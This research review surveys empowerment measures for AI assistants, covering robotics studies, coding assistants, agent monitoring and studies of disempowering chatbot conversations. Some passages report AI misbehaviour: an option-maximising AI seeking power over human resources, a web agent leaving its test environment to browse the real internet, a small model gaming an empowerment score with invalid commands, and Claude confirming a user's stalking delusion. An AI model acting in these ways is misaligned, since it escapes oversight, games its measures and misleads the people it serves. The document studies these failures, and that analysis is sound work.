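| B and C open, person goes to each half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B and C open, person goes to B nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| B and C open, person always goes to B | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B, C and D open, person picks a door at random | 1 bit | 0.92 bits |
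| Only B open | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Someone who always goes to B has no effective empowerment, because an observer who knows their habits learns nothing from watching them choose. Opening D reduces effective empowerment for the person who picks doors at random, because they now end up in the room behind C and D two-thirds of the time.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also interprets mutual information geometrically. Each action leads to a different distribution of future states, and the paper equates mutual information with the distance from the average distribution to the furthest one the person can bring about. The two are equal when the person chooses actions in the pattern that maximises the information, but not for every pattern. For the person who goes to B nine times in ten, the furthest distribution comes from going to C and is about 3.3 bits from the average,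 while the mutual information is 0.47 bits. Describing a person as having a wide range of possible futures therefore fits empowerment better than effective empowerment.

### Which measure an assistant should use

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to lock door C, and the person has always gone to B. Locking C reduces their empowerment from 1 bit to 0 but leaves their effective empowerment at 0. A robot that considers only effective empowerment has no reason to keep C open until the person starts using it. That is a serious weakness in a measure meant to protect people who may change their minds, especially if the robot can't unlock the door again.

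Empowerment has the opposite weakness, because it counts options that a person can't use in practice. If a twelve-digit code opens door C and the person doesn't know it, empowerment still counts room C because some sequence of key presses leads there. Effective empowerment gives the room almost no weight, because the person almost never enters the right code. Effective empowerment is also easier to estimate, since the robot can observe how the person behaves but not how they would behave if they used every action as well as possible.

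A robot can increase effective empowerment without giving the person any new options. If the person goes to room B nine times in ten and room C otherwise, because they prefer B, the robot could make them less sure, perhaps by praising C, until they went to each room half the time. Their effective empowerment would rise from 0.47 bits to 1 bit only because they had become less decided.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a theoretical reason to use effective empowerment anyway. If the robot looks far enough ahead, then

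average reward ≥ (e/β) · √(effective empowerment)

where β is how rational the person is and e ≈ 2.72. The proof assumes that people are noisily rational, that every state is reachable, and that their possible reward functions are spread uniformly over the states. Under those conditions, high effective empowerment guarantees that people do reasonably well on average. But the average covers all the possible reward functions, so it says little about someone who only ever wants to be in B. The uniform spread is also a strong assumption, because most people care about which room they are in far more than about where in the room they stand.

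Ordinary empowerment seems better for deciding which options a robot should leave alone, provided the designer counts only actions the person knows how to take. Effective empowerment is more useful for checking whether people have started to use an option the robot gave them, though neither measure can show whether they wanted that option.

### Whose options count

Both formulas can apply to any agent. If the robot locks door B and keeps the key, the person loses 1 bit of empowerment and the robot loses none. A robot maximising its own empowerment would have a reason to keep the key. The person's score also depends on what the robot will do. If the robot shuts door C whenever the person walks towards the door, the person has no choice of room, even though both doors are open now.

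*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* assumes a single human, but it notes that designers could easily apply the method to one chosen person in a group. They could also reverse the sign so that the same software reduces that person's control.

Some people propose that an advanced AI should have the broader aim of preserving optionality, meaning the range of futures that remain open to the world. They argue that an AI that can't predict what it will need should avoid closing off possibilities, whatever its goals are. It would then have a reason to protect people, since people keep producing new ideas, technologies and ways of living. But if people began to close off possibilities faster than they created them, the AI would lose that reason and might have a reason to stop them. Adding up possibilities across the whole world also allows trade-offs between people and other things,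 so the AI could lock someone's door if this opened enough possibilities elsewhere.

The argument also depends on the AI being uncertain about its *own* future needs. This uncertainty gives the AI a reason to keep its own options open, and it might do that best by taking control of resources that people use. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows other writers in defining power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. By this definition, an AI that maximises its own options is seeking power, which worries many safety researchers.

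An AI can gain some kinds of power without anyone else losing any. Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do many things, from *power-over*, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to through wealth, and patients gain it through better health. An AI could likewise become much more capable while people gained options. Its own gains don't show whether people have lost anything, so it should measure their options directly.

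Bales then describes three kinds of human disempowerment. One is incapacitation, which means losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, including the ability to get food and shelter and to form friendships. Empowerment comes closest to measuring this, but only if the states it distinguishes include the things that make a life go well. Otherwise, someone with a thousand television channels and no way to meet anyone could have a high score.

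Domination means being under another agent's illegitimate power, which empowerment can miss. If a robot holds the keys to B and C but always leaves both doors open, the person still has 1 bit of empowerment. Some philosophers would say the robot already dominates them, because it could lock the doors at any time. Bales concentrates on cases where AI systems use such power, but a person deciding whether to accept the robot might reasonably care about unused power too. The score also doesn't show why an option is missing. *Ranking Sets of Objects* gives the example of someone who can't become a professional footballer, either because of a physical disability or because the state bars Black players. The missing option is the same, but the loss of freedom seems greater when the state has taken it away.

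Disenfranchisement happens when humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales imagines people keeping control of most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Everyone on Earth might still have plenty of choice in daily life. A measure of each person's near-term options would hardly change, because few individuals had much influence over civilisation to begin with. Bales relates this loss to *power-with*, people's ability to act together towards shared ends. Adding up individual scores would probably miss this collective ability.

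## Assistants that increase a person's control in games and robotics

An assistant can use a measure of choice only if it can calculate the measure quickly enough to act on it. Exact empowerment is slow to compute because it depends on every sequence of actions a person could try. With six possible actions at each step, there are about 60 million ten-step sequences. Researchers who have built assistants on this principle use estimates that are faster to compute, and the choice of estimate affects how well the assistants work.

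### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues call their method Assistance via Empowerment, or AvE. The robot learns by trial and error to maximise the reward function R₀(s) + c · E(s), where E is the person's empowerment. On a small grid, they estimated E by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves, counting the distinct final states and taking the logarithm of that count. If the person is surrounded on each side by blocks they can't move, every sequence ends in the same state, so E is log 1, or 0. Once the robot moves a block away, the count rises.

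The position of a spacecraft or a robot arm varies continuously, so almost every sequence ends somewhere slightly different and counting the final states doesn't work. AvE instead simulates a few random sequences from the current state and measures the variance of the final states, which is the average squared distance from their mean. Suppose four sequences leave a lander 2, 4, 6 and 8 metres along the ground. The mean is 5 and the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. If the lander is falling too fast to steer, the same sequences might end at 4.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 5.5 metres, with a variance of 0.25. The robot therefore gets a larger bonus for keeping the lander in the first state, where the thrusters make more difference.

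Variance doesn't separate the effects of a person's actions from those of chance. If gusts of wind alone scattered the lander between 2 and 8 metres, the variance would still be 5, although the pilot's empowerment would be zero. A conference reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues described a robotic wheelchair that can use a pedestrian crossing or jaywalk. The crossing almost always gets the occupant across safely, while jaywalking can end in many ways, so a wheelchair that maximised variance might jaywalk. Du and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that using variance as a stand-in for empowerment assumes the same amount of noise in every state.

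The stand-in also gives more weight to how far apart outcomes are than to how many there are. A lander that can reach only 0 or 10 metres has a variance of 25, while one that can reach 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10 metres has a variance of 12.5, even though it has three more places to land. Van Hees made much the same objection to measuring freedom by the range of a person's options.

Du and colleagues checked the stand-in on a swinging pendulum, whose true empowerment they knew. Both measures were highest when the pendulum was balanced upright, where a small push can send it either way, and low when it had too little energy to swing over the top. This result is reassuring for systems with little noise, but it doesn't test the wheelchair's problem.

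### Freeing a trapped person

The first experiment was the block-moving simulation in which goal inference sometimes left the person stuck. The person headed straight for a goal square on the grid. The robot could see the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it could move a block to any open adjacent square. In one version the person started in a corner behind two blocks, and in the other in the centre with a block on each side. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

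| How the robot chose its moves | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Variance stand-in | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
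| Robot told the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference can fail even when the list of candidates includes the true goal. When every square was a candidate, half the people in the centre still never reached their goal, because the robot was uncertain which square it was and put a block on it. A designer who tries to fix a misspecified list by adding every possible goal may therefore do no better than one who leaves out the true goal.

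The step counts make goal inference look faster than it is because they exclude failed trials. When the assistant treated every square as a possible goal, successful trials took 2.27 steps, fewer than the 2.57 with a short, correct list of goals. This is probably because the people who reached their goals had nearby ones. A fair comparison of speed includes only the methods that always succeeded. Of these, goal inference with the short list took 2.57 steps and empowerment took 4.8.

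Which method is better then depends on how often the list is right and how much a failure costs. Suppose a list of two candidates includes the true goal with probability *p*, and a person in the centre loses *T* steps whenever the robot fails. Goal inference takes an average of

2.57p + (1 − p) · (0.55 × 3.3 + 0.45 × T)

steps, against 4.8 for empowerment. If *T* is the full 1,000 steps, inference is faster only when *p* is above 99.5%. If the person would give up after 20 steps and do something else, 73% is enough. A robot in a workshop with two tools on the bench can probably meet the lower threshold, while a robot in a family's kitchen might not.

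Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is the best strategy when the set of goals is small and correctly specified. They also point out that its failures would be easy to repair. A person waiting beside a block that covers their goal has less room to move than they could, so a robot that switched to increasing empowerment would move the block away. The robot could start by inferring the goal and switch when the person stopped making progress, though it would need a way to distinguish a person who is stuck from one who has reached their goal.

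### Landing a spacecraft

AvE's second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags are in a different place each time, and most people find the game very hard. An AI copilot received the player's commands and could replace them with its own. It could sense the craft's position, speed and tilt, but not where the flags were.

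Du and colleagues first paired copilots with simulated players with various faults. A player that chose the wrong action 30% of the time landed successfully in 11.6% of games when playing alone, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot, and 30.7% with a copilot that also received the variance bonus. A player that kept repeating its last action landed about as often without the bonus (38.4%) as with it (37.3%).

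Twenty people then tested the copilots. After 25 practice games, each person played 50 games with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The order varied between participants. They landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot (standard deviation 9 percentage points) and 33% of the time with the one that received the bonus (standard deviation 7 percentage points). A gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.0001).

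On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. That difference was no longer statistically significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they had asked. The only difference that remained significant was that participants found parts of the task easier with the new copilot. They commented that it steadied the craft but somewhat reduced their control of the side thrusters. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the bonus made people feel more in control, though it is good evidence that the bonus helped them land.

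The experiment is even weaker evidence that an assistant can do without inferring goals. Both copilots were trained on a reward for landing between the flags and could see the player's last 20 commands, so both could earn more reward by inferring from those commands where the player was heading. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues described the method as a combination of goal-agnostic and goal-oriented assistance. The experiment shows that adding a bonus for control improved an assistant that was already learning to help with a goal. If *c*, which set the size of the bonus, was too high, the copilot mostly hovered. Participants played with the value that had worked best in simulation.

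Another reviewer questioned whether 50 games were enough for the copilots to learn anything from a real player, since each had already trained for 500 games with a simulated one. The study didn't include a copilot with no further training, which would have answered this. A third reviewer noted that in both of AvE's environments, being able to reach more states directly raises the chance of reaching the goal. That makes them favourable tests of the method. A harder test would have been a grid with some dangerous squares, or a game in which the player had to give up room to manoeuvre to win.

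### Counting what another agent can reach

A closely related method trains a helper by rewarding it for the number of states another agent can reach. Researchers tested such helpers in three simulated environments where the other agent could succeed only with help. The helpers received no information about the other agent's task, yet performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better.

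In a world without chance events, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so empowerment and the state count rank situations in the same order. They can still lead to different decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a robot can either give a person 8 reachable states for certain or take a gamble that is equally likely to leave them with 1 or 16. The gamble averages 8.5 states, so a robot that maximises the state count takes it. The safe choice gives 3 bits of empowerment and the gamble averages 2, so a robot that maximises empowerment refuses the gamble. The logarithm makes the robot more careful about leaving someone with almost no choice, which seems desirable.

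### Estimating influence without simulating the future

Random simulations become less useful as the environment grows, because a few of them cover only a tiny fraction of what could happen. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces them with neural networks that learn from recorded play. The method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), aims to increase effective empowerment, which is the influence people have, given how they actually behave.

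The quantity it needs is a comparison of two probabilities: how likely a future state is given the person's action, and how likely it is if the action is unknown. Estimating either one directly is hard when a state is a whole image of a kitchen. ESR instead trains three networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a *representation*:

- φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) represents the current state together with the robot's and the person's actions.
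- φ′(s, aᴿ) represents the same moment without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a state some random number of steps later.

Multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how well a present moment matches a future state. The networks learn to produce good scores through a matching exercise. The software takes a batch of moments from recorded play, along with the state that followed each one, and the networks have to pair them correctly. For moment *i*, the training maximises

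log [exp(φᵢ · ψᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φᵢ · ψⱼ)]

where ψᵢ is the true future and the sum runs over all the futures in the batch. If there are three futures and the scores are 2 for the right one and 0 for the others, the fraction is e²/(e² + 2), or about 0.79. A second term asks for the reverse, picking the right moment for each future. Researchers call this a *contrastive loss*, because the networks learn by contrasting true pairs with false ones. The same exercise trains φ′, which has to manage without knowing what the person did.

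A fully trained φ · ψ equals the logarithm of how much likelier a future is after this moment and these actions than it is in general, up to a constant. The score φ′ · ψ is the same with the person's action left out. Subtracting one from the other cancels the general likelihood of the future and leaves the robot's reward:

r = (φ − φ′) · ψ(s⁺) = log [P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s, aᴿ)] + constant

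Suppose both doors in the hallway are open and the person chooses each room half the time. They walk towards B and end up there. The probability of that outcome was 1 given their action and 0.5 without knowing it, so the reward is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, ignoring the constant. If the robot had shut door C, the person would have ended up in B anyway, so both probabilities would be 1 and the reward would be 0.

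If a person goes to B nine times in ten and to C otherwise, the robot's reward is 0.15 bits for each trip to B and 3.3 bits for each trip to C. The average, 0.47 bits, is the person's effective empowerment. The reward depends on the person's habits, even though the robot never estimates which room they prefer.

The robot alternates among playing alongside the person, updating the three representations, and using ordinary reinforcement learning to increase the reward. It has to plan ahead for this to work, because clearing a path usually takes several moves and the first few may not give the person any new option. In one test, a version that chose whichever action most empowered the person at that moment did far worse than the standard version, which also valued the person's future influence.

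### The Overcooked results

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* first reports tests on harder versions of AvE's grid. With two blocks, ESR and AvE eventually performed about equally well, though ESR took longer to learn. With five, seven or ten blocks, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than a robot that moved at random. Goal inference and reward inference also failed on every version except the easiest. AvE had freed people from four blocks every time in its original experiment, so its poor results with five may depend on details of the set-up as well as on the number of blocks.

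The main test used Overcooked, a video game in which players cook and serve dishes together. The assistant moved ingredients and plates around the kitchen while a simulated person, trained to imitate recorded human players, did the cooking. The reward-inference assistant tried to recover the person's reward function from their behaviour. The average scores in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* were:

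| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR came first in all three kitchens, but its competitors were weak. Reward inference did about as well as a random helper in two kitchens and much worse in Cramped Room, where AvE almost stopped the cooking. An assistant that had correctly inferred that its partner wanted to serve food should have easily beaten a random one. These results show that ESR is a large improvement on AvE and on one method of inferring rewards, but they are little evidence of how it compares with reward inference that works. AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built, would be a stronger competitor.

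In one episode from Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. This made the person's choice of pot matter more. Filling the second pot might have produced a meal sooner, and an assistant that knew the aim was to serve as many dishes as possible would have had a reason to do that.

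ESR also depends on conditions that may not hold for a household robot. It must observe the person's actions, which are obvious in a game with a few buttons but not in a real kitchen. It assumes that the person and the robot observe the same states, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that a robot able to restrict what it observes might earn reward without helping. The robot also learns by trial and error with its partner. Each run took between five and ten hours even in fast simulation, and few people would tolerate a clumsy kitchen assistant for that long. The paper includes no tests with bystanders or with real people, who could behave quite differently from the simulated cook. Yang and colleagues have since found that both goal inference and empowerment can leave a bystander with less control.

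### Later tests with people

Later work has tried other ways of helping people without choosing a goal for them. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, a copilot for Lunar Lander learned from expert demonstrations with the goal hidden, and stepped in to keep the player out of states that would be bad whatever the goal was. Players reported more autonomy with it than with a conventional copilot, and preferred it both to that copilot and to flying alone. This is better evidence about people's sense of control than AvE's survey.

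The copilot, however, only protects the player from a crash, which would rule out every landing site, and otherwise leaves them to fly. It doesn't try to maximise their options. This protection may be enough when the worst outcomes are easy to identify, but it wouldn't free the person on the grid, who can't move but is in no danger.

Robots that infer goals can help people while reducing their sense of control. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a study in which 24 people used a robot arm to grasp objects and could set how much of the movement the robot controlled. More goal-directed help from the robot lowered their sense of agency, the feeling that they were causing what happened. Counting successful grasps or steps to a goal would not measure this loss. But the loss comes from the robot taking over the movement, and an assistant that infers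 a person's goal could instead just remove obstacles.

Goal inference has meanwhile improved. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) uses a particle filter to infer goals, a method that keeps many weighted guesses and revises them as evidence arrives. Twelve people tried the resulting robot assistant, two rival assistants and direct control. The new assistant reduced the time they spent steering, and they found it roughly as intuitive as direct control. Eleven liked it best, and the other preferred direct control.

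The study included a scene unlike those the assistant had been prepared for, so the result bears on the worry that an assistant's list of possible goals may be incomplete. Participants complained that one rival assistant "often resisted their inputs" and that the other "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal". The ordinary copilot in AvE's study had similar faults, and sometimes swung the lander left while the player was trying to go right. In this study, better inference was enough to win over nearly all participants, without any bonus for the person's control.

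## Language-model assistants and human choice

A robot can take away a person's choice by shutting a door, but a language model is more likely to do so by making the choice itself while doing work the person asked for. Someone who accepts forty lines of suggested code may also accept a wrong assumption in line twelve, and then has to find and undo it. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried to train a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. They derive their method, Empower, from effective empowerment, which is the influence people have, given how they actually behave.

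### Where Empower stops

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. To make a training example, Ellis and colleagues take a finished program and cut it at a random point. Everything before the cut counts as what the programmer has typed so far. They then find the largest number of further tokens, *i*, for which

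−log₂ π̂(next *i* tokens | text so far) < η

Here π̂ is the probability a language model assigns to the whole stretch of text, and η is a threshold the researchers choose. The rule picks the longest stretch with a probability above 2^(−η), and the assistant learns to write that stretch and stop.

Suppose a programmer has typed this much:

```python
scores = [72, 95, 88]
for score in
```

The finished program continues with `scores:` and then, on the next line, `if score > 90:`. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

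| Next piece of text | Its own probability | Probability of the whole suggestion so far |
|---|---|---|
| `scores` | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| `:` and a new line | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| `if` | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| `score` | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| `>` | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| `90` | 0.20 | 0.02 |

With η at 0.32, a suggestion must be at least 80% likely. The assistant learns to finish the first line and stop, because the programmer might next want to print the scores, add them up or pick some out. With η at 4, the minimum is about 6%, and the assistant continues as far as `if score >`. This longer suggestion assumes that the programmer wants to pick some out and leaves them to choose only the cut-off.

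The link to effective empowerment is that a token can influence the later text only if it was uncertain in the first place. If *a* is the person's next token and *f* is the later text, then, given the text so far,

I(a; f) = H(a) − H(a | f) ≤ H(a)

where H(a) is the entropy of the token, meaning the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(a | f) is the uncertainty that remains once the later text is known. When nearly every programmer would type `scores` next, H(a) is close to 0. The person therefore gives up almost no influence by letting the assistant type it.

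H(a) is only an upper bound, so a high value doesn't mean that the choice of token matters. Empower may stop before a variable name, for example, even though the program runs the same whether the programmer types `i` or `k`. The estimate of the bound is also rough, because it uses the one token in the recorded program instead of averaging over everything the person might have typed. It is too low when that token is the one most people would type there, and too high when the token is rare. Because the rule adds up uncertainty over the whole stretch, a suggestion can also end where the person has no decision to make. If every token is 97% likely, their combined probability falls below 80% at the eighth token.

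A more basic problem is that Empower leaves less to the person as prediction improves. A model that could predict a programmer's every line would never reach the threshold, and would write the whole program. That may be fine for code, since most people want a working program more than they want to choose each line. But Empower leaves a decision to the person because the assistant can't predict it, not because the decision is theirs to make. Someone who thinks people should reach their own conclusions, even when a system could predict them, would want a different rule.

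### Results with simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems, with language models acting as the programmer. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own, for up to 50 rounds. They compared Empower with alternatives that included untrained assistants, with and without a ten-token limit, and assistants trained on stretches of fixed or random length. The table gives the share of problems solved.

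| Assistant | Simulated programmer | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-27B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first every time, although its lead in the fifth row is about the size of the standard error. The 192% average improvement reported in the abstract appears to come from a single comparison, the largest with a trained alternative (28.2% against 9.7%). The results don't include a simulated programmer working alone. Some of the alternatives may have made the programmer perform worse than with no assistant, in which case part of Empower's lead comes from interfering less.

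Gemma or Llama, rather than a human, generated the training programs, and each assistant then helped the same model that had generated its training data. This makes the simulated programmer unusually easy to predict. The trained alternatives had the same advantage, so it doesn't explain Empower's lead over them.

### The study with human programmers

Eighteen people then worked on one of two Python problems, one of which was to track a player walking around a grid with lava in it. They spent 25 minutes working alone and 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Neither they nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. One was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

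Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more (p = 0.015). That p-value matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give 0.03, still reasonable evidence of a preference. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be due to chance.

| Average in the study | Empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown per person | about 208 | about 333 |
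| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People accepted a larger share of the Empower assistant's suggestions, but it made far fewer, so they accepted about 17, compared with 21 from the untrained assistant. They also deleted less text per accepted suggestion from Empower, but that may only be because its suggestions were shorter. If accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted 22% of the text they accepted from Empower and 16% of the text they accepted from the other assistant. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants got further with the problem.

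### Preserving choice or making surer suggestions

People might have preferred Empower because it left decisions to them, or because it interrupted less often, with shorter suggestions that were more often right. The human study can't separate these explanations, since the two assistants differed in training, suggestion length and suggestion frequency. The study used an η of 4 because people in a pilot tended to prefer it. At that setting, the assistant could learn from stretches that were only 6% likely. That is a loose standard for "predictable", and such stretches can include a decision or two, as in the example with the scores.

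The simulations provide better evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. With Llama-3.3-70B as the programmer and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the programmer accepted 54% of suggestions from the untrained assistant with the ten-token limit and 32% from Empower. But it solved 28.2% of problems with Empower and 15.6% with the untrained assistant. The point at which suggestions stop therefore seems to matter, at least for simulated programmers.

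But stopping in the right place doesn't necessarily preserve choice. An engineer who had never heard of empowerment might also tell an assistant to stop when it is unsure, to avoid mistakes. Ellis and colleagues say participants preferred the assistant because it writes only as long as it is confident about what comes next.

The two aims lead to different behavior when a choice is predictable but important. Suppose most programs of a certain kind delete old files after 30 days. Empower would fill in 30, although this may be the one number the programmer needs to think about. An assistant designed to protect choice would stop there, but would choose between `i` and `k` without stopping. Nobody has compared such an assistant with Empower, so the results are stronger evidence that stopping when unsure helps than that it helps by empowering the programmer.

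### Measuring an agent's own control

Language models increasingly act as agents that browse websites and use software on a person's behalf. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures how much control such agents have. Its estimator, EELMA, turns each page or message into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" count as nearly the same state. It then estimates the agent's effective empowerment, not the user's, using the same kind of matching exercise as ESR.

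Song and colleagues' estimates of empowerment ranked situations almost correctly on small puzzles where they could calculate the true value, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Estimated empowerment also tracked ability fairly well. When agents solving the Tower of Hanoi could no longer reason before acting, their empowerment fell from 0.29 to 0.09 bits and they performed worse. On three of four groups of web tasks, agents with more empowerment earned more reward.

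The exceptions are more useful for applying the measure to people. On a set of customer-service tasks that all the models nearly always failed, the smallest model scored highest because it invented many different invalid commands. Each produced a different error message, and EELMA counted the variety as control. An assistant trained to raise its user's score on this kind of measure could likewise produce many different replies that don't help the user. On the Reddit tasks, one agent scored well because it left the test environment in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet.

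That last score is an error if the goal is to measure ability, but it is close to what someone monitoring for agents that go where they shouldn't wants to detect. Song and colleagues tested this use directly on a shop's administration site, where the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details averaged 0.27 bits and typing invalid ones averaged −0.09 bits. The negative value is a side effect of the approximation. So the estimator could detect when an agent gained access, without relying on a list of forbidden actions.

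Such a monitor can't detect whether the user has lost anything. It gives the same score to an agent that logs in because its user asked it to and an agent that logs in when it wasn't supposed to.

### HumanAgencyBench

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of assistant behaviour that they think support a person's agency, which they define as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through action. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of messages from imaginary users and filtered them for quality, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. Another model, o3, graded the assistants' replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. For example, it deducted seven points for giving a student the final answer. The averages below cover 25 models.

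| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out essential information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of something like money | 42% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39% |
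| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as partner or financial adviser | 33% |

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall and were the most likely to hand important decisions back to users, scoring 59.5% against 17.8% for xAI's. But they were also the most likely to steer people away from unusual values, scoring 25.1% on avoiding this against 56.2% for Meta's. Scores could also fall between generations, as they did on social boundaries, from about 90% for Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for Claude 4 models.

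Newer models asked far more clarifying questions, with scores from 62% to 81% for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Su and Cardie found that models rarely asked about ambiguous factual questions, but they tested mostly older models on questions that were easier to answer by guessing. All 25 models in HumanAgencyBench date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to the models people use now. They do show that support for agency doesn't reliably improve with general ability.

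The grading seems sound. In a check with 468 people, o3 agreed with the average human score better than individual people agreed with each other. It is less clear whether the six behaviours belong together. An assistant scores well on the value-manipulation tests by doing what the user wants, however strange, but it scores well on the tests about important decisions by going against the user's wishes. In those tests the user has explained why they would like the assistant to decide, and handing over a decision is also a choice. Sturgeon and colleagues recognise that these judgements are debatable, and they discourage developers from treating the scores as a target.

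The benchmark also doesn't measure what happens after the assistant replies. Each test is a single message, and no real person's options change as a result. An assistant that answered every question about changing jobs with "only you can decide" might score well without making people any better able to decide.

### Disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude models rated each relevant conversation on a scale from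 none to severe, and over 95% of ratings were within one step of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these, Claude might tell someone that their theory of being stalked by a network of colleagues was "CONFIRMED". Severe cases of the other two kinds, which were rarer, included people who treated the assistant as a judge of whether their partner was abusive, and people who had it write every message in a romantic relationship, choose the emojis, and decide how long to wait before sending.

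The rates vary widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software. Evidence of actual harm was scarcer. In 0.048% of conversations people appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it ("it wasn't me"). These are probably underestimates, since few people return to the same conversation to report what happened.

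A measure of options would miss nearly all of this, because the person with the scripted romance is still free to write their own messages. Sharma and colleagues say explicitly that their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. They can therefore describe a loss that empowerment can't, but their definition requires some notion of a person's authentic values, which a designer who wants to avoid modelling values could not use.

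### What the ratings imply for training

Sharma and colleagues also looked at over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, and this was true for all three kinds of disempowerment.

Developers train reward models on people's judgements, and training a language model on the resulting scores can turn raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose someone asks whether their sister is manipulating them. One reply says yes, and another asks what happened. If raters choose the first 60% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores that reply about 0.4 higher than the other. A language model trained only to maximise that score does best by saying yes every time, rather than 60% of the time.

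The ratings of conversations with signs of actual harm show which mistakes such training could correct. When people had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, ratings were well below average, probably because many of them had expressed regret. When people had come to believe something false, ratings were above average. Like Bob after his conversion to conspiracy theories, these people were pleased with the system that had misled them. Collecting ratings a week later instead of immediately might catch more of the regretted messages, but it would do little about the false beliefs.

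Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it isn't clear which replies people liked, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. People who choose to leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. In the same data, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in who leaves feedback could explain the increase.

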